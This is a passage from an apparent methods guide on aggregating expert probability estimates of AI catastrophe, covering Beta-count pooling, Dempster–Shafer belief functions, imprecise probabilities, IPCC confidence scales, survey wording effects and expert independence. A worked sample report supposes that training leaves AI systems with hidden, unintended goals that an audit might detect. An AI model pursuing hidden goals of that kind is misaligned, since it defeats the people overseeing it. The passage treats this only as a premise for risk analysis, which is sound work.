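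Adding counts is correct only if the experts' evidence is independent, meaning that no case appears in more than one expert's count. If the first expert's ten systems were all among the second expert's hundred, the right answer would be the second expert's 0.4. If ten experts have all read the same paper and each reports Beta(40, 60), adding their counts gives Beta(400, 600), which makes the estimate look ten times as well supported as it is. Experts in AI risk read many of the same papers, so the analyst should reduce the total for any overlap she can find. She should also subtract any starting allowance that every expert included, such as one imaginary case on each side. In the example above, this gives Beta(40, 68), whose mean still rounds to 0.37.

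The cases must also be of the same kind, and experts must report their evidence honestly. An overconfident expert who claims the equivalent of 1,000 cases will dominate the result. Like any other self-reported confidence, the claimed number of cases can be inflated by overconfidence, and the analyst could reduce it if the expert did poorly on seed questions.

Adding counts can be badly misleading when experts disagree about which theory is right. Suppose Ada's view of claim A is Beta(90, 10) and Ben's is Beta(10, 90). Adding their counts gives Beta(100, 100), which puts nearly all its weight between 0.43 and 0.57, a range that both experts confidently reject. An equal-weight mixture of their distributions has the same mean, but it describes their opinions much better because it has one peak near 0.9 and another near 0.1.

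### Why one decision needs only the mean

Someone who has to make a single decision based on claim A may have no reason to prefer the mixture or Beta(100, 100) over the other, even though they look very different. In standard decision theory, the best option is the one with the highest *expected utility*, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. With any second-order distribution, the overall chance of an event is the distribution's mean. For example, if the right probability is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, the chance that A is true is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.5. Beta(100, 100) also has a mean of 0.5, so it gives each option the same expected utility.

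Suppose a company is about to release one of the AI systems that might leak customer data. A leak would cost it $20 million, and a filter that would certainly prevent one costs $3 million, so the filter is worth buying if the chance of a leak is above 15%. If the company's view is Beta(1, 9), the chance is 10% and the expected loss is $2 million, so it shouldn't buy the filter. The same is true if its view is Beta(10, 90), because the chance is still 10%.

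Confidence matters if the company can learn something before it decides. For example, it might test one comparable system. If that system leaks, Beta(1, 9) becomes Beta(2, 9), and the estimate rises to 18%. The expected loss is now about $3.6 million, so the company should buy the filter. Beta(10, 90) becomes Beta(11, 90), and the estimate rises only to 10.9%, which isn't enough to change the decision.

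A company with the first view would save about $640,000 by buying the filter after a leak, and it expects a leak in one test out of ten. The test is worth up to about $64,000 to that company and nothing to a company with the second view. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* uses meta-uncertainty in this way. Before a decision, meta-uncertainty indicates how much new information would change the estimate. When it is time to choose, a decision maker can reduce it to the mean.

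Replacing a distribution with its mean can give the wrong probability when one unknown affects several events. Suppose the company releases two systems that share the same unknown leak rate. With Beta(1, 9), the chance that both leak is 10% × 18%, or about 1.8%, because the first leak would be evidence of a high rate. With Beta(10, 90), it is about 1.1%. Replacing each distribution with its mean at the start would give 1% in both cases. The analyst should therefore carry the full distributions through the model and take the mean of the final risk. In a model like Carlsmith's, the difficulty of alignment is probably a shared unknown that affects several propositions.

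This argument also depends on expected utility. In some decision theories, including the one Hill combines with his pooling method, confidence can affect a choice directly when the stakes are high.

### The attempt to "dissolve" AI risk

"Dissolving AI risk" uses second-order distributions to argue that the risk is lower than Carlsmith's multiplication suggests. It replaces his single probability for each of six propositions with a distribution of possible values, then repeatedly draws one value for each proposition and multiplies them. Most of the products are small. One low value is enough to make a product small, and the other values can't offset it because none can be greater than one.

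Two propositions are enough to show the effect. Suppose each has a probability of either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal chances. The average for each is 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives 0.25. With the spread included, the product is 0.04 a quarter of the time, 0.16 half of the time and 0.64 a quarter of the time. The median drops to 0.16, but the mean is still 0.25 because the 0.64 offsets the smaller products.

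The MTAIR team found the same pattern in its software. The team started with Carlsmith's six probabilities, which multiply to about 5%, and gradually increased the uncertainty around each. The median of the result fell to about 0.75%, but the mean fell only very slightly. The team attributed that slight fall to holding each input's median constant. When it held each input's mean constant instead, the mean of the result was stable. Since the chance of a catastrophe is the mean, *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* calls the apparent drop in risk an illusion.

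The team also replied that the effect reverses in a model where survival, rather than catastrophe, requires several conditions to hold. Suppose survival requires two conditions, each with a probability of 0.2 or 0.8. The median chance of survival is then 0.16, so the median risk is 0.84, up from 0.75 without the spread. The mean risk remains 0.75. If greater uncertainty made the world safer in the first model, it would have to make the world more dangerous in the second, although the models differ only in whether they multiply the probabilities of the steps to disaster or the steps to safety.

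A similar calculation does work for the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has detected alien civilizations in a galaxy with so many stars. In 2018 Sandberg, Drexler and Ord showed that the paradox largely disappears once the uncertainty in each factor is included. They wanted to know the chance that there are no other civilizations, which depends on how often the product of the factors is very small, not on its mean. The mean can be thousands of civilizations even when there is a good chance of none, if most of it comes from a few scenarios with enormous numbers. For Carlsmith's question, the product is already a probability, so the chance of a catastrophe depends only on its mean.

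The spread of simulated risks can still be useful. The low and high values may reflect some fact that people could discover, such as whether developers can detect hidden flaws in their systems. If so, the fact that most of the values are low suggests that research could reveal a low-risk world. But until someone makes that discovery, the small chance of a very high risk still counts in full toward the combined probability.

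The MTAIR team's calculation treats the six inputs as independent, although the team says that their covariances are probably not zero. If people who expect alignment to be hard also expect attempts at correction to fail, the covariance is positive and the mean should rise, as it did from 0.25 to 0.41 for Ada and Ben. The reply shows that uncertainty alone doesn't lower the risk, but the software may still underestimate it.

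### What Carlsmith's reviewers thought

The software also includes estimates from the AI safety researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy. The results depend heavily on the settings.

| Estimates used | Uncertainty added | Probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer's own six answers | None | Median reviewer: 9.15% |
| "Median of all reviewers" | "Reviewer's spread" | 10% chance of exceeding 17%; 5% chance of exceeding 27% |
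| A selection of reviewers, in a later graph | Spread across the reviewers | 50% chance of being below 1%; 10% chance of exceeding 15% |
| Carlsmith's own six answers | Rising from none ("View across range of meta-u") | Median falls from 5% to about 0.75% |

For "Reviewer's spread", the software converts the reviewers' answers to each proposition to log odds and fits a bell curve with the same variance. It then draws from each of the six curves separately and multiplies the resulting probabilities. The article does not explain why the later graph differs from the earlier result. The difference could come from a different choice of reviewers, because the user can select any subset of them.

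Each draw from the fitted distribution is a composite that might combine one reviewer's view of alignment with another's view of how well people would respond. The article is therefore not quite right to interpret the second row as meaning that about 10% of experts put the risk above 17%. For Ada and Ben, drawing the two answers separately produces risks of 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01 with equal chances. The risk is above one half for only a quarter of these composites but for half of the real experts, and the mean falls from 0.41 to 0.25. Mixing answers this way probably accounts for some of the gap between the median reviewer's 9.15% and the later graph's median of less than 1%.

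The MTAIR team also doubted that any probability obtained by combining such different estimates could be a credible basis for expected utility, so it fitted a second-order distribution instead. But its own argument implies that a decision maker who uses this distribution will still reduce it to the mean, so the distribution doesn't remove the need to decide how much each reviewer counts. To get a single estimate, it would be better to calculate the risk separately for each reviewer who accepted Carlsmith's breakdown, and then take a weighted average of the results.

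## Reporting disagreement that the weights do not settle

If Ada puts the risk of a catastrophe at 0.81 and Ben puts it at 0.01, an analyst who weights them equally gets 0.41. The analyst would get the same number if both had said 0.41. The weights wouldn't matter then, but when the experts disagree this much, a small change in the weights changes the estimate a lot. Readers who see only the combined figure can't tell whether the experts agreed, so the analyst has to report more than one number.

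### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, starts with the example of a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance that the die lands on a side they know has a star is 1/6, which Lohn calls the *Belief* in a star. The chance that it lands on a side that could have a star is 4/6, which Lohn calls the *Plausibility*. The gap between them, 3/6, is ignorance. If the person had to give a single probability, they might say 1/3, because one of the three sides they have seen has a star.

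Both terms come from evidence theory, also called Dempster–Shafer theory. According to Shafer (1992), one of its main examples is a partly reliable witness. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a man of murder, the accusation supports a Belief of 0.8 in his guilt. The other 0.2 isn't evidence of innocence, because an unreliable witness may still accuse the right man.

Lohn writes an opinion about AI risk as three numbers that add up to one, [C, N, I], which stand for certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. Belief in a catastrophe is C, and its plausibility is 1 − N. An expert who says "20%" might mean [0.2, 0.8, 0], which leaves no room for ignorance, or [0.2, 0, 0.8], which contains no evidence against a catastrophe. To find out which, Lohn suggests also asking how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that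 it won't.

The answers could change how people understand a dispute. In the adversarial collaboration of 2023, the concerned participants initially put the probability of a catastrophe at 25%, and the skeptics put it at about 0.1%. Lohn points out that both groups could have had the same Belief in a catastrophe, with triplets of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] for the concerned participants and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] for the skeptics. They would then have disagreed only about the case against a catastrophe and how much they didn't know. Their reasons suggest that their Beliefs did differ, but nobody asked them the questions that would settle it.

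### Combining two triplets

An analyst who only partly trusts an expert can multiply C and N by the expert's reliability and move the rest to ignorance. At 30% reliability, [0.2, 0.8, 0] becomes [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

In Lohn's example, two experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 15% and 20%. The analyst combines their estimates by multiplying every part of the first expert's triplet by every part of the second's.

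| First expert's evidence | Second expert's evidence | Full trust | 30% reliability | Counts toward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Catastrophe | 0.03 | 0.0027 | Catastrophe |
| Catastrophe | Unknown | 0 | 0.0315 | Catastrophe |
| Unknown | Catastrophe | 0 | 0.0420 | Catastrophe |
| No catastrophe | No catastrophe | 0.68 | 0.0612 | No catastrophe |
| No catastrophe | Unknown | 0 | 0.1785 | No catastrophe |
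| Unknown | No catastrophe | 0 | 0.1680 | No catastrophe |
| Unknown | Unknown | 0 | 0.4900 | Ignorance |
| Catastrophe | No catastrophe | 0.12 | 0.0108 | Conflict |
| No catastrophe | Catastrophe | 0.17 | 0.0153 | Conflict |

Of the two best-known rules, Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides everything else by one minus the conflict, so that the total is one again. Yager's rule adds the conflict to ignorance.

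| Rule | Belief, full trust | Plausibility, full trust | Belief, 30% reliability | Plausibility, 30% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.076 | 0.59 |

Under both rules, trusting the experts less raises the Belief in a catastrophe. With full trust, the only row that supports a catastrophe is the one where both experts' evidence points to it. Each expert's evidence is mostly against a catastrophe, and the two independent sets of evidence reinforce each other. At 30% reliability, one expert's evidence can support a catastrophe on its own because the other's may be disregarded as unreliable. These cases supply 0.0735 of the 0.0762 in the first three rows. The discount also lowers the Belief against a catastrophe, from 0.958 to 0.419 under Dempster's rule.

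The effect reverses if trust falls far enough. For a reliability of r, Dempster's rule gives these two experts a Belief of

(0.35r − 0.32r²) ÷ (1 − 0.29r²).

The Belief peaks at about 0.106 when r is roughly 60% and falls to zero when r is zero, so a higher Belief doesn't always mean the experts have made a stronger case. The Plausibility rises steadily as trust falls. An analyst should never report the Belief without the Plausibility.

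Ada and Ben's risks show how much the choice of rule can matter. With full trust, Dempster's rule combines 0.81 and 0.01 into 0.041, with no ignorance. The result is so low because Ben's number is much further from even odds than Ada's. Yager's rule gives a Belief of 0.008 and a Plausibility of 0.81, and the gap between them is a much better warning that something is unresolved. But it treats the whole gap as ignorance, although neither expert reported any. Two experts who said they knew almost nothing could produce a similar gap, so the analyst should report the conflict (0.80 here) separately.

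Both rules also assume that the experts' evidence is independent, but many experts in AI risk have read the same articles. For such experts, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling of the triplets instead, which gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7] at 30% reliability.

### Turning a triplet back into a probability

Analysts can get a probability from a triplet in more than one way. Lohn uses C ÷ (C + N), which ignores the unknown part. In effect, this assumes that the unseen sides of the die have stars as often as the seen ones. With this formula, the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] gives 0.25. If the analyst instead splits the unknown part evenly between the two outcomes, she gets 0.001 + 0.498, or 0.499.

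An even split is called the pignistic transformation. Cobb and Shenoy prefer a method based on the Plausibilities and show that the two methods can give qualitatively different probabilities. With only two outcomes, their method divides the Plausibility of a catastrophe by the sum of the two outcomes' Plausibilities. For the die, Lohn's formula gives 0.33, an even split gives 0.42 and the Plausibility method gives 0.44.

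When ignorance is high, most of the final probability comes from the conversion formula. An analyst who collects triplets should therefore still ask for a probability, and Lohn recommends adding his two questions to the usual one rather than replacing it. He concedes that the answers might be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with his questions. He had not yet seen anyone use Belief and Plausibility for AI risk, so there are no results to judge them by.

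### Zadeh's and Pearl's objections

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh criticized Dempster's rule in 1984 with an example about two doctors. One is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, the other is 99% sure that the patient has a concussion, and each allows a 1% chance of a brain tumor. Dempster's rule keeps only the tumor, the one diagnosis both doctors consider possible, so the combined Belief in a tumor is 1, although both thought it very unlikely.

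Defenders reply that the mistake is trusting both doctors completely when they contradict each other. If the analyst treats each as 99% reliable, the same rule gives about 0.49 each to meningitis and concussion and less than 0.02 to the tumor. R Project's *Zadeh Example*, a reworking of the case in statistical software, also ends with odds of about 50 to 1 against the tumor. This is a fair defense, but it should worry anyone who plans to use the rule. One percentage point of doubt about each doctor changed the tumor from certain to very unlikely, and nobody can measure an AI expert's reliability that precisely. A later critique, *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination*, objects that the rule can let one source dictate the result. For example, if one expert's triplet is [0, 1, 0], the combined Belief in a catastrophe is zero unless another expert is completely certain that one will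 happen, in which case the rule gives no answer.

Judea Pearl's *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990) identifies a different problem, with if-then statements. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that governments will act if the next AI accident is small, and 90% sure that they will act if it is large. The probability that they act is then 0.9, whatever the size of the accident. But if an analyst enters the two statements as separate pieces of evidence and combines them with Dempster's rule, the Belief that governments will act is only 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, because both statements are needed to prove that they will. Carlsmith's argument consists almost entirely of if-then statements, so triplets are poorly suited to representing the steps within a model like his. They are safer for describing the evidence for a single claim.

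Pearl came to accept a limited use of this kind. In a 1999 mailing-list post, he wrote that his difficulties ended once he interpreted Belief as the "probability of provability", the chance that the evidence proves the claim. The Belief in a star is 1/6 because that is the chance of landing on a side where the star is certain. This interpretation also explains why Belief can't replace probability in a decision. A company deciding whether to pay for a safeguard needs to know how likely a disaster is, including disasters that nobody can prove are coming.

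### Sets of probabilities

An expert who doesn't want to commit to one number can give a set of them, such as "between 0.4 and 0.6". Philosophers call this an *imprecise probability*. *Climate Change Assessments* (Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, 2017) illustrates the appeal with the example of a coin that someone knows nothing about. A probability of one-half for heads would be mostly a guess, like Sam's 30% for the late train, and giving a wide range would be more honest.

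An expert who gives a single range has to decide how wide to make it. Bradley and colleagues therefore use Hill's nested sets, which give several ranges for the same claim. A forecaster might put the chance of rain at 0.4 to 0.6 with low confidence, 0.3 to 0.7 with more confidence and 0.1 to 0.9 with more still. She only has to rank the ranges by confidence, whereas to set the weights used in pooling she would have to say *how much* more confidence one answer deserves than another.

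In Hill's approach, the stakes determine which range to use. A decision maker might accept the narrow range when choosing whether to carry an umbrella but want the wide one before canceling a rocket launch. The experts supply the ranges, and the decision maker chooses how much confidence the decision requires. This keeps the decision maker's attitude to risk out of the experts' estimates.

The decision maker also needs a rule for choosing with a range. The best-known one is *maximin expected utility*, which gives each option f the value

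V(f) = the lowest expected utility of f for any probability in the set,

and picks the option with the highest V.

The decision whether to buy a filter that prevents data leaks shows how this differs from using the mean. Suppose the company's best guess for the chance of a leak is 10%. It puts the chance at 8% to 12% with low confidence and at 5% to 20% with high confidence. The table compares the original decision with one where every amount is a thousand times smaller.

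| | Small stakes | Large stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a leak | $20,000 | $20 million |
| Cost of the filter | $3,000 | $3 million |
| Expected loss without the filter, at 10% | $2,000 | $2 million |
| Range the company uses | 8% to 12% | 5% to 20% |
| Highest expected loss in that range | $2,400 | $4 million |
| Choice using the mean | No filter | No filter |
| Choice using the range | No filter | Buy the filter |

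The company makes the same choice in both columns if it uses the mean, because dividing every amount by a thousand doesn't change which option is cheaper on average. If it uses nested ranges, it buys the filter only when the stakes are large, even though it has the same evidence in both cases. Averaging the probabilities in its range, weighted by its confidence in each, would amount to using the mean.

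### Objections to ranges

The philosopher John Broome, whom Bradley and colleagues quote, thinks that people who lack firm probabilities should still do their best with the numbers and "stick with expected value theory". In the filter example, if 10% really is the company's best estimate, and it faces many such decisions with unrelated errors in its estimates, it will spend more on filters than it saves. Someone who favors ranges will answer that the company can't rely on the 10% estimate.

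Maximin is also very cautious. If the company knew nothing and used a range of 0% to 100%, it would pay $19 million for the filter. Bradley and colleagues mention less cautious rules, such as averaging the best and worst expected values. With equal weight on each, the company's expected loss over the 5% to 20% range would be $2.5 million, so it wouldn't buy the filter for $3 million. The choice therefore depends on the rule as well as the range.

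A person who chooses by maximin can even turn down a sure gain. Suppose she gives claim A a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. One bet pays her $15 if A is true and costs her $10 if it is false. Another pays $15 if A is false and costs $10 if it is true. She refuses each bet on its own because, at the least favorable probability in her range, it has an expected loss of $7.50. Yet the two together would earn her $5 whether or not A is true. Anyone with a single probability for A would accept at least one of them. She can avoid the mistake by considering both bets at once, but that is harder for a government whose departments decide separately.

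The caution gets worse when experts disagree about assumptions. A range that includes both Ada's risk and Ben's runs from 0.01 to 0.81, and an analyst using maximin would judge a proposed safeguard only by the 0.81, in effect giving Ada all the weight. The analyst could leave Ada's number out of the narrower ranges, but that would mean deciding that Ben's theory is more credible, which the analyst was trying to avoid. Ranges are more useful when experts share a theory but are unsure of a quantity in it.

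### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses two scales to describe uncertainty when it summarizes science for governments. The first assigns probability ranges to words, so that "likely" means 66% to 100%, for example, and "very unlikely" means 0% to 10%. The second rates confidence at five levels, from very low to very high, according to how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees.

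The panel's fifth assessment report gave both a likelihood and a confidence level for ranges of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubles. It called a value between 1.5°C and 4.5°C likely, with high confidence, and a value above 6°C very unlikely, with medium confidence. Bradley and colleagues recommend reporting some findings at two levels of confidence. In their illustration, the chance of more than 6°C is below 10% with medium confidence and below 20% with high confidence. A city planning a sea wall could use the 20% figure, while someone with less to lose could use the 10% figure.

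*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a critique of this proposal, argues that the panel couldn't carry it out. The panel would need to collect every probability curve that fits the evidence and rank the curves by plausibility, and according to the critique, nobody has a principled way to do that. Nor could the panel just use the curves in published studies, since each usually reflects only part of the evidence. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025), in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, reply that they never required a particular procedure, and that the panel's sixth report did use a version of the one the critique rejects. The ranking problem is worse for AI risk. Climate scientists have several lines of physical evidence to combine, while an analyst who ranked Ada's and Ben's probabilities would mostly be ranking their theories.

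American intelligence agencies also separate likelihood from confidence. Their analytic standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, defines "likely" as 55% to 80%, which differs from the IPCC's range. Under the directive, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers may confuse them. IPCC reports often put both in one sentence.

Most readers don't keep track of how the IPCC defines its likelihood words. In experiments by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, people who read the panel's sentences took these words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range next to the word helped. Readers seem even more likely to miss the panel's convention that a probability given without a confidence level implies high or very high confidence.

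There is less evidence about how to present confidence. *Communicating projection uncertainty and ambiguity in sea level assessment* describes the research on sea-level reports as limited and unsystematic, though the findings generally support the sixth report's practice of stating both kinds of uncertainty openly. For AI risk, it is probably best to print the numbers and explain in a sentence why confidence is low, because "low confidence" alone could mean that the experts have little evidence, that they disagree, or both.

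The sample report below follows this advice for Ada and Ben, whose numbers are invented. It leaves out Belief and Plausibility, because neither expert rated the evidence for and against. It also assumes that, before an audit of a current AI system, both experts agreed on how likely the auditors were to find a hidden goal under each theory.

### Sample report: the risk from unintended goals

A catastrophe results if ordinary training leaves advanced AI systems with goals nobody intended (claim A) and people then fail to correct the problem in time (claim B).

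Our combined estimate of the risk is 0.41, but neither of our two experts believes the risk is close to that. We have low confidence in the estimate because no one can yet test the systems in question and the experts hold opposing theories of how AI systems acquire goals.

| Position | Weight | Claim A | Claim B, if A is true | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's theory | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
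| Ben's theory | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Combined | 1 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.41 |

We weighted the theories equally because we found no good reason to prefer either. The weights are our judgment, and no track record supports them. Moving 0.1 of weight from Ben's theory to Ada's raises the combined risk estimate by 0.08.

| What might change | Combined risk |
|---|---|
| Ada's theory gets a weight of 0.3 | 0.25 |
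| Ada's theory gets a weight of 0.7 | 0.57 |
| Being right about A says nothing about who is right about B | 0.25 |
| A theory we haven't thought of gets a weight of 0.1 | 0.37 to 0.47 |
| The audit finds a hidden, unintended goal | 0.65 |
| The audit finds none | 0.17 |

The audit figures are based on the assumption that the audit's result changes the weights on the theories but not the risk under each theory. Both experts put the chance that the audit finds a hidden goal at 0.8 if Ada's theory is right and 0.2 if Ben's is.

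Some decisions don't depend on settling the dispute. If a safeguard is worth its cost whenever the risk is above 5%, it is worth buying unless Ada's theory deserves a weight below 0.05. A measure that is worth its cost only when the risk is above 50% is worth buying only if her theory deserves a weight above 0.61, so we suggest waiting for the audit before deciding on it.

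## Testing the weights and keeping them current

The sample report gives Ada's and Ben's theories equal weight because its authors found no good reason to prefer either. An analyst can test how much the result depends on that judgment, even though nobody can check the judgment itself against an outcome. She should decide beforehand what would count as a failure, and the best standard is usually whether the decision would change. If a safeguard is worth adopting whenever the risk is above 20%, a test fails when it moves the estimate across 20%.

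| Check | What the analyst does | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Recalculates the risk with the same weight for every expert | The decision changes, and she has no evidence for the unequal weights |
| Leave one out | Drops each expert in turn, then each school of thought | One person or one theory decides the result |
| Vary the weights | Moves each weight over its plausible range, alone and together with others | Equally defensible weights lead to different decisions |
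| Ask again | Repeats the questions after some weeks | Without new evidence, experts move about as far as they differ from each other |
| Reverse the claim | Asks for the chance that the claim is false | An expert's two probabilities don't add up to about one |
| Reword the claim | Asks for the same thing in other words | The wording affects the answer more than the choice of expert does |

Testing a panel's average by dropping one expert at a time can make it look more stable than it is. Suppose six experts on a panel of ten put the risk at 0.81, as Ada does, and four put it at 0.01, as Ben does. The average is 0.49, and dropping any one expert moves it only to 0.45 or 0.54. But dropping all six in Ada's school lowers it to 0.01, and dropping all four in Ben's raises it to 0.81.

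Changing one weight at a time can also miss cases where changing several together would reverse a decision. If a risk requires two independent claims to be true, and each has a pooled probability of 0.4, the risk is 0.16. If other defensible weights would lower either probability to 0.3, changing one gives a risk of 0.12 and changing both gives 0.09. A safeguard that is worth buying only when the risk is above 0.10 would still be worth buying after either change alone, but not after both.

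When experts answer again after some weeks, the analyst should ask for their reasons, because an expert may have changed their mind for a good reason, such as reading a new paper. Stable answers are weaker evidence than they seem, since experts may remember their earlier numbers. Asking about the opposite claim makes them less likely to repeat a number from memory. If Ada gives 0.9 to "training leaves unintended goals" and later gives 0.3 to "training leaves only intended goals", her answers add up to 1.2 instead of 1, and the analyst should show her both and ask which she stands by. The analyst can also ask what would have to go right for people to survive, instead of what would have to go wrong.

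### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts, a research group, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues, and it randomly assigns different wordings of some questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys, whose wording effects are still instructive although the forecasts are dated. In 2023, half of the respondents gave the chance that AI would reach a milestone within a fixed number of years, and the other half gave the number of years until the chance reached a fixed level. For machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, the first group's answers implied an even chance within 34 years, while the second group's implied an even chance within 17.

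The same survey gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at all *tasks* by 2047, but at all *occupations* only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues don't know why they aren't. The occupation questions began with particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and only the task questions included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption.

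The fourth survey collected its answers in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the survey's 1,580 respondents gave dates of 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, which are still 56 years apart. Both dates became earlier in the 2023 round and again in the 2024 round. An analyst can therefore trust a change between two rounds with the same wording more than either date.

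The questions about extinction show a smaller effect. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives the three versions. In the broad version, respondents estimate the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another adds that the cause is people's inability to control AI, and the third adds a limit of 100 years. The version about control covers only some of the cases in the broad version, so its probability can't be higher. Yet its median in 2023 was 10%, against 5% for the broad version.

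The doubling of the median exaggerates the difference between the groups. In the control group, 51% of people gave at least a 10% chance, compared with 47% in the broad group, a gap that could be due to chance. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a few answers can move the median from 5% to 10%. The median for the broad question also doubled between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Analysts comparing wordings should look at the mean and the share of high answers as well as the median.

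The answer format may matter far more. AI Impacts describes an experiment in which people first read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then gave their answers as "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those from the usual format. AI Impacts replies that it knows of only one such result, and that someone who meant one in a million would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. The second point is a good argument if people have a number in mind before they read the question, but if they make one up on the spot, it may depend largely on the format.

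To measure a wording effect, the analyst has to change only the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a median of about 50% on a version of the broad extinction question. That version had an extra word, but the audience had also chosen to attend, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years after the 2023 survey. Nobody can say how much of the gap between the two surveys came from the wording.

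A survey of thousands can give each wording of a question to a random group. In a panel of ten, two groups of five would differ mainly because of who was in them, so each expert should answer both wordings some weeks apart. If the answers still disagree, the analyst can report both. She should also show how uncertain the forecast is. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* suggests summarizing its forecast for the automation of all tasks or occupations by the years when the chance reaches 20% (2048) and 80% (2103), not just the median year.

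### Double counting

Twenty experts who agree may have learned their view from the same three papers. Suppose each expert's estimate has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ. The error of their average then has a variance of

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n,

where n is the number of experts. For independent experts the variance would be σ² ÷ n. The panel is therefore worth only

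n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent opinions. With 20 experts and a correlation of 0.5, this is 20 ÷ 10.5, or about 1.9. A hundred such experts would count as 1.98, because the number can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ.

One outsider whose errors are unrelated to the others' would help more than the next eighty insiders, but only if the analyst gives that person enough weight. If she averages all 21 people equally, the effective number of independent experts rises from 1.9 to 2.1. If she gives the outsider about a third of the weight, it rises to 2.9.

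The formula uses the correlation between experts' *errors*, which can't be inferred from agreement alone because experts who all know the right answer also agree. With seed questions, the analyst can estimate the effective number of independent experts by dividing the experts' average squared error by the squared error of the panel's average. If these are 100 and 49, for example, the panel is equivalent to about two independent experts. The number is probably lower for a debated assumption, because experts who share a theory will be right or wrong together.

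Without seed questions, she can ask the experts which sources they relied on most, where they trained, and who employs and funds them. Identical figures or phrases in their written reasons also suggest that their opinions may not be independent. She can also ask how each would answer if a particular paper turned out to be wrong. If six experts would all abandon their original answers, those six should share one weight.

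This remedy can change the result a great deal. Suppose the six experts on Ada's side all work in one laboratory and rely on its results, while the four on Ben's side reached their views separately. Counting the six as one opinion lowers the panel's average from 0.49 to 0.17. Because the average depends on how the experts are grouped, an analyst could choose a grouping that gives the answer they prefer.

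### Incentives and advance commitment

Experts may also have a stake in the answer. Jackson and colleagues say that developers of advanced AI have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down the risks of their systems. A safety researcher's funding may depend on people taking those risks seriously. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article about interviews with current and former staff of AI companies, reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged people to be suspicious of her because the laboratory pays her.

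Self-selection can also bias surveys, in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, while Saeri and colleagues suspect that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk are more worried than other experts. AI Impacts checked for the second bias by looking only at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. This makes it unlikely that especially worried respondents produced the overall median, though a median at a round number can stay the same even when the underlying answers differ.

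Excluding everyone with a stake would be a mistake, because company employees may have seen results that nobody else has. Portfolio notes that the latest AI Impacts survey probably already underrepresents staff of the leading companies, since those companies publish less and less at the venues it recruits from. It is better to have experts declare their interests, and then repeat the leave-one-out check, leaving out one employer or funder at a time. Experts with a stake can supply evidence and argue for a theory while somebody else sets the weights. Jackson and colleagues apply a similar rule to organizations, under which one that has sold services to a developer shouldn't later audit it.

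The analyst's own choices deserve as much suspicion. Three pooling methods gave risks of 0.17, 0.25 and 0.41 from Ada and Ben's answers, and each method has defenders. An analyst who sees all three results before choosing a method can pick the one that suits her client and still give a respectable reason for it.

The analyst can guard against this by writing down the weighting rule before the first answers arrive and leaving a dated copy with someone else. The document should cover who counts as an expert, how to group experts who share sources, which pooling rule to use, when to discard an answer, and what would make each check fail. A trial run on invented answers will show whether the rule is complete. A reasonable rule for discarding an answer because the expert misread the question is that the expert must confirm the misreading before anyone calculates how the result would change. If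 the analyst later finds that the weighting rule is bad, she can use another, as long as she reports the results under both.

If a team fixes everything in advance, it can't use preliminary results to concentrate on the branches that matter. The earthquake studies deliberately show the team those results before it settles the weights. A team that does this can't claim to have chosen its weights without knowing how they would affect the results. It can keep the preliminary weights in the final report and explain every change to the review panel, which would at least expose a series of changes that all push the risk in the same direction.

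### Checks on a model that outcomes can't validate

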